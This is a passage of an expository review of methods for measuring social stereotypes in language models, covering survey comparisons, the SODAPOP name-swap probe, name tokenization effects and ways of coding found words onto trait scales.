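SeT on RoBERTa matched the survey best. Its tau of 0.199 means that about 60% of pairs were in the same order in the model and the survey, compared with 50% for guessing. Its precision of 0.653 means that about 98 of 150 picks were right, compared with 75 for guessing. CEAT on the same model did no better than guessing on precision and barely better on tau.

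Cao and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate, on a scale where a tau of 0.10 to 0.19 is weak, 0.20 to 0.29 is moderate and 0.30 or more is strong. Their tau of 0.199 is moderate only when rounded up. The fairer figure is 0.174, which excludes the four groups used to choose the templates and is weak on the same scale. Removing those groups lowered all six results that depend on templates and slightly raised both CEAT results, which use no templates. Overfitting would produce this pattern, although the four groups may also have been easier for other reasons.

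The case for SeT over the older measures also weakens without the pilot groups. SeT's lead over corrected ILPS on RoBERTa shrinks from 0.024 to 0.001, and on BERT it falls behind CEAT. The evidence supports using either SeT or corrected ILPS with RoBERTa, but gives no real reason to prefer one. The correction for split words doesn't always help, either. It made almost no difference to ILPS on RoBERTa before the pilot groups were removed, and it eliminated the agreement on BERT, where the chosen templates also differed.

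A low tau might be due to noise in the survey, because noisy averages limit how well even a perfect probe can score. Cao and colleagues don't report how closely two sets of raters agree, but their published averages allow a rough check. Across the sixteen scales, tau between white men's and white women's ratings of men is 0.61. Between white and Black raters, it is 0.50 for ratings of Black people and 0.32 for ratings of white people. Most of these averages come from small panels, some of only about six people. SeT on RoBERTa reached a tau of 0.200 for men, 0.393 for Black people and −0.033 for white people when compared with the full survey. Noise in the survey therefore can't explain most of the shortfall, at least for men and white people.

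### Differences between groups

Agreement varied widely from group to group. The table shows tau between SeT and the survey for eleven of the 25 groups.

| Group | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| Hispanic people | 0.483 | 0.283 |
| Black people | 0.393 | 0.209 |
| Buddhists | 0.383 | 0.533 |
| Immigrants | 0.283 | 0.400 |
| Muslims | 0.250 | −0.233 |
| Men | 0.200 | 0.383 |
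| Women | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Unemployed people | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| White people | −0.033 | −0.217 |
| Mormons | −0.083 | 0.283 |

Sixteen scales are few for a ranking, so these scores are weak evidence that RoBERTa absorbed American stereotypes of elderly people but not of Mormons. Two unrelated rankings of sixteen items will have a tau between about −0.36 and 0.36 in 95% of cases, and the range is wider when items overlap in meaning, as these scales do. Only four of RoBERTa's 25 results are above that range, those for elderly people, Hispanic people, Black people and Buddhists, and two of those four were pilot groups.

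Which groups match the survey also depends on the model. For unemployed people, agreement with the survey is near zero on RoBERTa but among the highest on BERT. For Muslims, it is positive on RoBERTa and negative on BERT. Elderly people and Buddhists are the only groups above the chance range on both models, and neither was in the pilot, so the evidence of a real match is strongest for them. For most other groups, the results can't show whether a model has learned the stereotype.

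Cao and colleagues don't break the results down by scale or dimension, so we can't tell from their paper whether the models match people better on agency, where raters tend to agree, than on communion, where they often disagree.

### Differences between raters

The researchers also compared RoBERTa's SeT scores with survey ratings averaged separately for different groups of raters. Overall tau was 0.187 for white raters and 0.151 for Black raters. Among white raters, it was 0.177 for men and 0.164 for women.

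These figures don't establish that the model reflects white Americans' view of society more closely, because white participants outnumbered Black participants by more than three to one, and smaller panels produce lower correlations even if the model matches both views equally well. The results for single groups vary widely, probably for the same reason. With Black raters, tau was 0.56 for Asian people, −0.60 for wealthy people and −0.84 for cisgender people, whose gender matches their sex at birth. For white people as the rated group, tau was 0.22 with white women as raters and −0.18 with white men.

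### People who belong to two groups

Cao and colleagues also used SeT on RoBERTa to score combinations that the survey did not cover, such as Black women or Catholic teenagers. A combination's scores usually resembled those of one of its two identities, with an average tau of 0.56 for the closer one. Reversing the word order, as in "Catholic teenager" and "teenage Catholic person", changed the scores little, with an average tau of 0.69 between the two versions. Age and political party tended to influence a combination's scores more than the identity they were paired with, while race and nationality tended to have less influence.

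The researchers were most interested in emergent stereotypes, which apply to a combination but to neither part alone. They measured these by subtracting the higher of the two parts' scores from the combination's score:

emergence = S(Black women, t) − the larger of S(Black people, t) and S(women, t)

Some results looked plausible, but others did not. For example, almost every nationality combined with "mechanic" came out as trustworthy and likable. Cao and colleagues found that "mechanic" alone scored low on those traits, and that adding a nationality raised the scores to about average. A combination can therefore get a high emergence score because one of its parts scores unusually low, even if there is no special stereotype of the combination.

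For a firmer test, Cao and colleagues used a 2013 study in which the psychologists Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau asked people to describe groups such as Black women in their own words. This check did involve coding, because Cao and colleagues assigned those words to the ABC model's dimensions. It covered only agency and communion, and only combinations of race with male or female gender.

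They treated the associations from the 2013 study as correct and calculated the model's precision (the share of its emergent associations that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct associations that it found). Precision was 0.83 and recall was 0.65, compared with 0.72 and 0.50 for random guessing. Guessing reaches a precision of 0.72 because about 72% of the possible associations counted as correct. These figures imply that the model picked out about 34% of the incorrect associations, compared with 65% of the correct ones. This is better than chance, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper gives neither the number of associations nor a significance test.

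Guo and Caliskan had used the same 2013 data to test a different method, which looks for words linked to a combined group in an older kind of embedding that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. The method identified the words associated with Black women with 81.6% accuracy. But they tuned it on the test data, as Cao and colleagues did with their templates, by choosing the cut-off for counting a word as associated that worked best on those same words.

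## How can a probe find a model's associations without a preset word list?

Cao and colleagues could measure only associations with the 32 adjectives they started with. If a model links a group to cooking or to being funny, their sixteen scales don't capture it. Probes with other word lists have the same limitation, because someone has to think of an association before testing for it. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018), Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of an American researcher who never thinks to test for caste and so overlooks a model's bias against certain Indian surnames.

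Swinger and colleagues started from names instead of a preset word list. They grouped names with similar embeddings, then searched for the words most closely linked to each group. One group consisted of Israeli names, a category few researchers would have defined in advance.

Chat models allow a more direct search because they can write freely. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2025) had three models write short stories and extracted the characters' traits. They found "struggles to communicate" linked to Asian characters and "successful entrepreneur" linked to Black characters. The second association would be unlikely to appear on a list of known stereotypes. Preset tests may also be too easy for the newest models. *StereoTales* (2026) notes that Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a benchmark of known stereotypes, but reports more than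 1,500 over-represented associations in open-ended writing by 23 models.

An and colleagues' SODAPOP probe looks for associations in a model's mistakes on a multiple-choice test. The researcher still chooses the groups in advance, but not the words.

### From one question to thousands of wrong answers

The questions come from Social IQa, a collection of about 37,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. In one of them, Harry starts to speak and shocks everyone with what comes out. The question is "How would you describe Harry?", and the right answer is "a very aggressive and talkative person". The probe then works in four steps:

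1. Swap the name. An and colleagues used 220 first names: 25 each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, taken from an earlier bias test, and 120 Asian and Hispanic names from New York City records.
2. Generate distractors, or wrong answers. The researchers hide one word of the right answer and have RoBERTa fill the blank with its ten most likely words. They repeat this on the results until up to three words have changed. Harry's answer produced "a pretty smart and sensitive person" and "a very secretive and arrogant person", among many others.
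3. Build new questions, each with the right answer and two of the distractors.
4. Give the questions to a BERT model fine-tuned on Social IQa, meaning that it has had extra training on questions of this kind, and record which answers it picks.

The right answer to the question should not depend on whether the person is called Harry or Tanisha. If the model picks "arrogant" more often for one set of names, something about those names must be causing the difference.

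Automatic distractors can be nonsense or accidentally correct, so the researchers inspected 1,000 of them. They threw out 64 that contained only punctuation and scored the rest from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.85 for grammar and 1.81 for plausibility as an answer, so most were readable but wrong. Different names can also produce different distractors, because the name is part of the text RoBERTa uses to fill the blanks. The follow-up study *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) pooled the distractors from all names before testing.

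The method also needs a model that makes mistakes. The fine-tuned BERT answered 60.5% of the original questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing, which left plenty of errors to count. A much stronger model might pick these distractors too rarely for the counts to be useful.

### Success rate, relative difference and the permutation test

The basic measure is a word's success rate (SR) for a given name:

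SR(w, n) = distractors containing word w that the model picks for name n ÷ all distractors containing w for name n

For the name "Nichelle", An and Rudinger generated 5,457 distractors containing "violent", and BERT picked 183 of them over the right answer, a success rate of about 3.4%. The paper reports 3.28%, which would match 179 successes, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong.

To compare two sets of names, A and B, the researchers average the success rates within each set and subtract:

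d(w, A, B) = average SR(w, n) for names in A − average SR(w, n) for names in B

Some words succeed far more often than others for every name, so they divide by the mean of the two averages, m. This gives the relative difference (RD):

RD(w, A, B) = d(w, A, B) ÷ m(w, A, B)

A positive value links the word to A and a negative value links it to B. For example, if "brutal" succeeds 5.18% of the time for A and 4.82% for B, the difference d is 0.36 percentage points, the mean m is 5%, and the relative difference d/m is 0.072.

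The last step is a permutation test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference. The researchers mix the names from both sets, split them at random into new sets A† and B† of the original sizes, and calculate d again. After many such splits, the p-value is:

p = share of random splits in which |d(w, A†, B†)| > |d(w, A, B)|

A small p-value means that random splits rarely produce a difference as large as the observed one. The difference may still have a cause other than a stereotype.

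### Words from a single question

An and colleagues got their clearest results from one question, which they tested with 109,830 sets of answers for each name. The table shows the five words with the largest relative differences in each direction between Black-associated and white-associated female names.

| Black-associated | RD | p | White-associated | RD | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vicious | 0.073 | < 0.0001 | educated | −0.074 | < 0.0001 |
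| brutal | 0.071 | < 0.0001 | caring | −0.063 | 0.0007 |
| stubborn | 0.066 | 0.17 | aroused | −0.063 | < 0.0001 |
| possessive | 0.065 | 0.0015 | sweet | −0.060 | < 0.0001 |
| arrogant | 0.065 | 0.0002 | interesting | −0.058 | 0.0007 |

The next words continue the pattern, with "ruthless", "nasty" and "violent" for Black-associated names and "sophisticated" and "charming" for white-associated ones. The lists closely resemble a racial stereotype, but the differences are small. A relative difference of 0.073 means the two success rates differ by about 7% of their average, not by seven percentage points. In the invented example above, that was fewer than four extra mistakes per thousand distractors. An and colleagues' word tables don't give the underlying success rates, so readers can't convert the published differences into counts of mistakes.

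A word can also show a large difference that isn't statistically significant. "Stubborn" has the third-largest difference on the Black-associated side, but about one random split in six produces a larger one. "Gentle," further down the same list, has a difference of 0.043 and a p-value of 0.75. The success rates for these words must vary so much from name to name that a large gap between the two averages could easily arise by chance.

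The question probably influenced the theme of violence. The longer list for white-associated names includes "sound" and "sounds", which suggests the question was the one about the person who shocks everyone. If so, the right answer already called that person aggressive. RoBERTa would naturally generate "vicious" and "brutal" as replacements, and BERT would often have been choosing between two hostile descriptions instead of a hostile one and a kind one. The difference between the names would still be real, but a question about someone baking a cake might not have produced any violent words.

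The same question gave plausible results for gender. "Caring" (0.065), "sweet" (0.052) and "generous" (0.051) were linked to white-associated female names, while "arrogant" (−0.038), "ruthless" (−0.036) and "brutal" (−0.035) were linked to white-associated male names. "Woman" and "girl" were also linked to the female names, and "man" and "male" to the male names, which suggests that the probe can detect a connection that certainly exists.

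### Words pooled over fifty questions

Pooling more questions made the word lists harder to interpret. An and colleagues combined 50 questions that all asked how to describe someone, for a total of 19.2 million tests, and calculated success rates for 443 words. For Black-associated female names, the top five were "innocent" (0.060), "cousin" (0.042), "dead" (0.042), "ally" (0.040) and "violent" (0.039). For white-associated female names, they were "sticking" (−0.042), "outgoing" (−0.040), "loud" (−0.036), "funny" (−0.035) and "cook" (−0.032). "Violent" and "outgoing" could reflect stereotypes, but "cousin" and "sticking" are hard to understand as traits.

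In the gender results, "married", "parents", "pregnant" and "mother" were associated with male names, while "college" and "leader" were associated with female names. This contrasts with both human stereotypes and earlier tests, which link men with careers and women with family. All six differences were highly significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. An and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive and leave its interpretation open.

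Part of the difficulty may be that a word can succeed for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Each word appears inside a full answer, next to a right answer and another distractor, and its success depends on all of them. The relative difference also doesn't correct for how often the model makes mistakes with a name overall. If BERT made more mistakes with rare names, most words would succeed more often for those names. This could shift every score in one direction, but it can't be the whole explanation, because each set of names has some words that succeed more often for it.

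Another problem is that about 22 of the 443 words would pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance even if the names made no difference. Swinger and colleagues used a standard procedure to limit such false discoveries, but An and colleagues describe no correction. A strict correction would divide 0.05 by 443 and require a p-value below about 0.0001. "Violent" and "cousin" meet that threshold, but "dead" and "outgoing" do not.

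The overall pattern is stronger evidence than any one word. An and colleagues treated each name's 443 success rates as a profile and used an algorithm to sort the profiles into two clusters without group labels. The clusters separated Black-associated from white-associated female names with 90% accuracy, and white-associated female from white-associated male names with 98%. For Black-associated female and male names, accuracy was only 58%, close to chance.

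### Debiased models

An and colleagues also tested seven versions of BERT produced by four debiasing methods. Two try to remove information about race or gender from a trained model's embeddings. The other two retrain the model, one while randomly switching off more of its connections and the other on text with the identity words swapped.

In every version of the model, the clusters still separated Black-associated from white-associated female names with 88% to 90% accuracy. One method aimed at racial bias left "violent" almost unchanged, at 0.041 compared with 0.039 before. Retraining with more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) removed "violent" from the top fifteen, but "innocent" and "cousin" moved from the Black-associated list to the white-associated one, although neither difference was significant there. The pooled lists evidently depend on how the model was trained,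 even when the separation between names does not.

The racial associations may have survived the debiasing, as An and colleagues conclude, or the model may have been responding partly to features of the names unrelated to race. A method designed to remove race would leave those features in place.

### What else a name conveys

The most obvious such feature is social class. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) tested how Americans perceive names used in discrimination research. People were less likely to perceive a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers commonly chose it, as with Jalen and Nia, than if less educated mothers did, as with DaShawn and Tanisha. Tanisha is on An and colleagues' list. Names chosen because they strongly signal race can therefore also signal a less privileged background.

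*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* supports this with five surveys of more than 11,000 people in total. Americans tended to assume that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class. This matters most for agency, which includes wealth and status. A model that links "educated" to Emily more than to Latisha may have learned a stereotype about race, class, or both, and comparing names can't show which.

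Names are also an unreliable guide to a person's race. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, point out that Black and white parents in the United States give many of the same names, and that tools for guessing race from names are often wrong. This matters less for a bias probe than for a study of real people, because the probe needs names that readers perceive as Black or white, whoever has them. But the results then apply to distinctive names, and many Black Americans have names that are on neither list.

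### The number of tokens in a name

A model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a common name is usually a single token. An and Rudinger examined 5,748 American first names and found that white-associated and male names were the most likely to be a single token in BERT's vocabulary. Any comparison of Black-associated and white-associated names is therefore also likely to compare names with different numbers of tokens.

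To separate the two, they sorted 686 names into 24 groups by race or ethnicity, gender and token count (one, two or three). They then used SODAPOP to give each name a profile of success rates for 736 words. For any two groups, they averaged three randomly chosen profiles from each, assigned every name to the closer average, and counted how many names were assigned correctly. If names made no difference to the model, about half would be assigned correctly.

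For most pairs of groups, the accuracy was close to 100%. Single-token Black-associated female names separated perfectly from single-token white-associated female names, so token count can't explain the whole racial difference. But names of the same race and gender also separated when their token counts differed, so some of the separation isn't due to demographics. One exception was single-token Asian names, where male and female names were indistinguishable. The results were weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2, which split names into tokens differently from BERT. "Nancy", for example, is one token in BERT but two in the other models.

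An and Rudinger also fine-tuned BERT on a version of Social IQa sixteen times larger, with names spread evenly across the groups. This barely reduced the differences, which suggests that most of them came from BERT's original training.

For SODAPOP, these findings support the claim that race and gender affect the model but weaken the evidence for any particular word. An and Rudinger report how well groups of names separate, but not which words separate them. An and colleagues' word lists come from names with unmatched token counts, so "brutal" may be linked to Black-associated names, to names with several tokens, or to both. Comparing the word's success rates for one-token and three-token names within the same group would be one way to find out. If that gap were as large as the gap between races, the word would be poor evidence of a racial stereotype.

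Even that test would not control for name frequency. Single-token names tend to be more common in the training text, and An and Rudinger held token count fixed but not frequency. A difference between names is convincing evidence of a racial stereotype only if it persists among names that are equally common, divide into the same number of tokens and suggest a similar social class.

### Names in current models

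The same imbalance exists in newer vocabularies. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly 500,000 first names from Florida voter records against the tokenizers of 12 models. Among the more common names, 47.2% of white-associated ones were a single token in at least one model, compared with 17.6% of Black-associated ones. After adjusting for frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were still less than half as high for Black-associated names as for white-associated ones.

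They then matched each of 200 single-token names with a name of two or three tokens that had the same race and gender associations and a similar frequency and length. Partway through each model's processing, they measured how strongly it favoured adjectives such as "excellent" and "promising" for a fellowship applicant. On average, single-token names scored higher on promise, competence for a job and trustworthiness for a loan. The gaps were clear in Qwen, tiny in Llama and mixed in Ministral. By the models' final output, however, the fellowship gap had shrunk and the hiring gap had reversed. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that the number of tokens causes the gaps, because they couldn't see how often each name appeared in training.

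Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, found no sign of a token effect in a different task. They asked five small open models which of two names better fitted a sentence, such as one about a 45th birthday, and collected 300,000 answers. The names the models chose more often had about as many tokens as the rest. This is weak evidence against a token effect, because the researchers judged it from a graph and left token count out of their main statistical analysis. The order of the two names also affected the answers more than anything about the names themselves. Among the names' characteristics, gender mattered most, followed by age, popularity and race. In two of the five models, the small race effect favoured names less associated with white people.

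Studies of models' decisions have produced conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several, including one with more than 750,000 prompts, in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white-sounding female names. It also describes a test by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, and switching between rating and ranking the applicants had effects about as large as the demographic ones. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a name-swap study of five models, warns that a small difference may mean only that a model barely registers the race a name suggests.

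In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled the user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit statement. The models gave almost identical advice to users with Black-associated and white-associated names. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified users with Black-associated names as Black only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names, and Llama did so 5% to 11% of the time. Both were right more than 99% of the time when the prompt stated the user's race.

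The choice of signal could even reverse the result. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, the model favoured Black users with at least one signal and white users with another. A probe using only names can therefore miss racial associations that a different signal would reveal. The models gave yes-or-no answers or salary figures, so the findings don't show which traits they associate with each group.

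## How are freely found words coded onto the trait scales?

The survey has no scores for words like "vicious" or "sophisticated", so An and colleagues had to assign the words they had found to places on the sixteen trait scales before they could compare their probe with the survey.

The researchers ran the probe separately on each of 12 questions. For each group of names, they pooled the top words from all 12 questions and kept those with a p-value below 0.05. Three of the paper's authors then coded the words independently, without knowing which group the probe had linked each word to. A coder could assign a word to one scale, several or none, and chose which end of each assigned scale the word belonged to.

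Every assignment counts as one vote. For two groups, A and B, and a scale with the ends t and ¬t, the score difference is:

D = [C(A, t) − C(A, ¬t)] − [C(B, t) − C(B, ¬t)]

C(A, t) is the number of votes that place group A's words at end t, and C(A, ¬t) is the number that place them at the opposite end. If t is "powerful", a positive D means that A ranks above B on power, a negative D means that A ranks below B, and a D of zero gives no ordering. An and colleagues mark differences of 5 or more in either direction.

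### A worked example

In this invented example, a probe links four words to group A and three to group B, and three coders cast the votes below.

| Word | Group | Powerless – powerful | Threatening – benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruthless | A | 1 powerful (coder 1) | 3 threatening |
| brutal | A | 1 powerful (coder 1) | 3 threatening |
| innocent | A | 1 powerless (coder 2) | 1 benevolent |
| stubborn | A | none | none |
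| educated | B | 1 powerful (coder 2) | none |
| sophisticated | B | 1 powerful (coder 1) | none |
| caring | B | none | 3 benevolent |

On power, group A has two votes for "powerful" and one for "powerless", and group B has two for "powerful" and none for "powerless". A's score minus B's is (2 − 1) − (2 − 0) = −1, so A ranks below B.

Both of A's votes for "powerful" come from coder 1, who thinks that ruthless people tend to have power. Suppose coder 3 comes to agree. Coding only "ruthless" as powerful would raise the difference to 0 and tie the groups. But coder 3 would probably code "brutal" the same way, which would raise the difference to 1 and rank A above B. One coder's opinion about whether cruelty implies power would then have reversed the ordering, with no change in the model's associations.

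On "threatening – benevolent", the difference is (1 − 6) − (3 − 0) = −8, which exceeds the threshold of 5 in magnitude. "Ruthless" and "brutal" account for six votes because all three coders agreed on both. One word per group would also be enough, since lists with only "brutal" for A and "caring" for B would give a difference of −6.

A difference of at least 5 therefore does not indicate statistical significance. If four words fall on a scale, all three coders agree about each one, and chance alone decides which group each word belongs to, the difference will still reach 5 in 10 of the 16 possible arrangements.

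### Problems with counting votes

Near-synonyms make large differences even easier to reach. For the question that gave the clearest results, the words linked to Black-associated female names include "vicious", "brutal", "ruthless", "nasty", "violent", "fierce", "cruel" and "hostile", all with p-values well below 0.05. If three coders placed all eight words at the threatening end, that would add up to 24 votes.

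Those votes would be little more than one finding. The distractors came from filling in blanks, and words that fit the same blank often have similar meanings. BERT probably also responds similarly to similar words, so if one succeeds more often with a set of names, the others are likely to as well. Counting each cluster of near-synonyms once would reduce the problem, but An and colleagues don't describe doing this.

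A single word can also affect several scales. A coder might reasonably assign "cruel" to the threatening, cold, repellent and egoistic ends of four scales. If every coder did this for two such words, those words would pass the threshold on all four scales. The result would look like four separate matches with the survey, even though the same two words produced them all.

The counts also depend on how many words each group has. Suppose the probe links 20 words to group A and 10 to group B, and all three coders place a fifth of each group's words at the likable end. Group A then gets 12 votes and group B gets 6, although the same share of each group's words is likable. Dividing each group's votes by its number of words would solve this.

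An and colleagues don't report how many words each group contributed, but their printed lists show that the numbers can differ. For the same single question, they list the 15 words with the largest differences in each direction between white-associated female and male names. Fourteen of the words for female names have a p-value below 0.05, compared with nine or ten of the words for male names. (The p-value for "violent" is exactly 0.05 after rounding.)

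Even an adjusted count would measure something slightly different from the survey. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021) give the example of doctors and nurses in *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*. People rate both groups similarly high on warmth and competence, but when describing them in their own words, they mention warmth more for nurses and competence more for doctors. Vote counting would rank nurses above doctors on warmth, so a probe's results could contradict a survey's even if the model's stereotypes of both groups matched the raters'.

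Pooling the questions discards information too. A word gets the same votes whether it passed the threshold in one question or in all 12, and whether its relative difference was 0.07 or 0.01. Pooling also gives words more opportunities to pass by chance. A word that the model treats identically for both sets of names has about a 5% chance of passing in any one question. If it appeared in all 12 and the tests were independent, it would have a 46% chance of passing at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because the same names appear in every question and a word also had to rank near the top. Here too, An and colleagues describe no correction for multiple tests.

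Words that fit no scale drop out. This is harmless for "personality" or "sounds", which are on the printed lists but describe no trait. It matters more for "funny", which the probe linked to white-associated female names when it pooled 50 questions. Open-ended probes are useful for finding associations like this, but none of the sixteen scales has an obvious place for it. An and colleagues found no words that fit the "conservative – liberal" scale, so the probe produced no ordering on it.

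Finally, the votes don't account for the phrase a word came from. One of the published distractors is "a rather boring non talkative person". When the model picks it, the pick counts as a success for "talkative", although the phrase describes someone quiet. Negations like this may be rare, but a coder who sees only the word cannot notice them.

### Blinding and agreement between coders

The coders did not know which group each word came from, so that knowledge could not bias their coding. A coder who knew that "fierce" came from the list for Black-associated names might have placed it at the threatening end to match the survey, or at the confident end to avoid a stereotype.

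It doesn't remove the beliefs that coders bring to the words. Suppose all three coders think of violent people as poor and assign "violent" to the poor end of "poor – wealthy". Any group that the model links to violence will then rank lower on wealth, even if the model doesn't associate that group with anything to do with money. The resulting order of groups may well match the survey, but only because the coders share the raters' stereotypes. Three co-authors of one paper are likely to share more assumptions than three strangers would.

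An and colleagues don't report how often their coders agreed. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. A plain percentage would be misleading because most words fit only a few of the sixteen scales, so even careless coders would agree most of the time by leaving the same scales blank.

Another useful check would be to leave out one coder at a time and recalculate the orderings. Any ordering that changed would depend on one person's judgment. Neither check could detect a mistake that all three coders shared, so using coders from different backgrounds would also help.

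### Coding by embedding

One alternative is to place the words on the scales by computer. Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021) did this in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* for warmth and competence, the two dimensions of the stereotype content model. They used static embeddings, an older kind that gives each word the same vector in every context.

They began with lists of seed words whose meaning was clear, such as "friendly" and "trustworthy" for warmth and "smart" and "confident" for competence. They then calculated a direction for each dimension:

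warmth direction = average embedding of the warm words − average embedding of the cold words

The competence direction is calculated the same way, using words for competence and incompetence. The researchers use the two directions to convert any word's embedding into two coordinates, one for warmth and one for competence. The method always gives the same word the same coordinates, and it scores every word that has an embedding, including words a human coder would leave out.

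To test the method, Fraser and colleagues took 3,159 words that earlier researchers had labelled as high or low on warmth or competence. The best of five sets of embeddings put 85.0% of the warmth words and 85.8% of the competence words on the correct side. The weakest results were about 73% on each dimension, so accuracy depends heavily on the choice of embeddings. The test checked each word only on the dimension it was labelled for, so it did not show whether the method gives a cold word, for example, a sensible score for competence.

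That gap mattered when the researchers scored whole groups. They used StereoSet, a collection of stereotypical words that online workers in the United States wrote about various groups, and averaged the word scores for each group. For 24 groups, earlier psychological research predicted a quadrant, such as warm and incompetent for mothers. The averages fell in the predicted quadrant for 67% of these groups, compared with about 25% for random placement.

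Arabs were one of the exceptions. Surveys had found that Americans stereotype them as cold and incompetent, but the embedding method placed them as cold and competent. Fraser and colleagues suspect that this happened because words such as "violent" and "dangerous" suggest an ability to carry out one's goals. If so, the embeddings treated these words as coder 1 treated "ruthless". The same effect may also help explain why An and colleagues' votes put Black-associated female names above white-associated ones on power, contrary to the survey.

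Embeddings don't remove human judgment either, because somebody has to choose the seed words and decide which words to keep. Fraser and colleagues discarded any word whose embedding was too far from the average for its group. For grandfathers, this removed "wise", which workers had written four times, and "smart", but kept "feeble" and "antiquated". Grandfathers were then placed among the warm and incompetent groups, as predicted. The filter may have contributed to that match by removing words that imply competence.

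The embeddings can also contain stereotypes. Some workers had described prisoners as "black", and Fraser and colleagues removed all such words because racial bias in the embeddings could have affected the group's position on the scales. Less obvious words may carry the same bias. If the embeddings and the model under test learned from similar text, an apparent association in the probe's results may partly come from the coding.

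### Coding by dictionary

A dictionary here is a list of words, each with a fixed code. Nicolas and colleagues argue that human coding is slow and hard to standardise because different laboratories use different judges. Researchers make the coding decisions for a dictionary once, and every later study can reuse them.

The stereotype dictionaries started with words from the research literature. Repeatedly adding synonyms, antonyms and other related words from WordNet, a database of relations between English words, raised their coverage of Americans' free descriptions of social groups from about 20% to more than 80%. The ABC model's 32 adjectives are also a short list from the literature, so most freely found words need some kind of coding before anyone can compare them with the survey.

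A dictionary fixes how each word is coded, so a coder can't reverse an ordering by recoding a word such as "ruthless". But the decisions made in building the dictionary still affect every result, and they don't always fit the ABC model. For example, Nicolas and colleagues' seed list puts "competitive" under ability, while the ABC model treats it as the opposite of "unassertive". The expanded list also counts "stubborn" as a sign of agency, along with "bravery" and "decisive", and many coders would dispute that.

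*How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2024) tested how well dictionaries and embeddings recover people's own ratings. It used data that Nicolas, Bai and Fiske had collected from 400 online workers, who each described six groups in their own words and then rated the same groups on scales. Because the words and the ratings came from the same people, most of the disagreement between them should come from the coding or from the difference between describing and rating, and little from differences of opinion.

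Fraser and colleagues compared ten occupations, including farmers, lawyers and nurses. Embeddings and dictionary counts both generally came close to the ratings, and embeddings usually did better. The exception was assertiveness, for which the embedding scores had a rank correlation of only 0.53 with the ratings, which could arise by chance with ten groups. Farmers ranked last for assertiveness in the ratings but second in the scores computed from their adjectives.

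Coding can move a group from last place to second even when the words and ratings come from the same people, so it can do the same when the words come from a model. A mismatch between a model's coded words and a survey on a scale such as "unassertive – competitive" may therefore reflect the coding more than the model.

### Coding sentences and stories

Coders who see only single words lack the context that readers normally use. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) asked people to judge whole sentences instead. Their dataset pairs each of 1,633 social media posts, mostly political, with a person or group the post discusses. Four to seven fluent English speakers scored each pair from −3 to 3 on trust, sociability or competence.

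Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and 0.30 for competence. Averaging several people's scores for each item gave more stable results than individual scores. When the researchers split the scores at random into two halves and compared the averages, the correlations were 0.76 for trust, 0.68 for sociability and 0.56 for competence. Competence was still the hardest dimension to code.

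People sometimes interpret malice as a sign of ability, and the embeddings seemed to link the two as well. One post that called Hillary Clinton lying, conniving and murderous received the lowest possible scores for trust and sociability but +1 for competence. Another that compared Donald Trump to Hitler received +2 for competence. Coding "ruthless" as powerful is therefore defensible, but other people, with equally good reasons, will code it differently.

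*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the same problem in longer texts. It asked 16 language models for bedtime stories addressed to a daughter or a son, and counted words from dictionaries of agency, communion and other categories. It also left out negated words and corrected for multiple tests, precautions that An and colleagues did not describe.

To check the word counts, three people read 50 pairs of stories. Both stories in a pair came from the same model and had the same narrator and country, but one was for a daughter and the other for a son. The readers judged which story emphasized each quality more, and by how much. The table shows how closely the readers agreed across four qualities, and how well the difference in word counts tracked their median judgment.

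| Quality | Agreement between readers (alpha) | Correlation of word counts with readers |
|---|---|---|
| Communion | 0.758 to 0.797 | 0.672 |
| Agency | 0.758 to 0.797 | 0.249 |
| Family | 0.758 to 0.797 | 0.120 |
| Ability | 0.758 to 0.797 | 0.044 |

Only the correlation for communion was clearly above zero. The readers agreed about agency, so its low correlation can't be due to a vague question. A more likely reason is that stories show agency through events. A girl who repairs a broken bridge has a lot of agency, even if the text contains no word like "determined". Communion may depend more on words such as "kind" and "gentle", which a dictionary can detect.

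The three readers were all fluent English speakers aged 18 to 25 with engineering backgrounds and Sinhala as their native language, so a more varied panel might have agreed less. The study's findings also don't apply directly to An and colleagues' method, because those coders judged words from short descriptions of a person, which contain little plot to miss.

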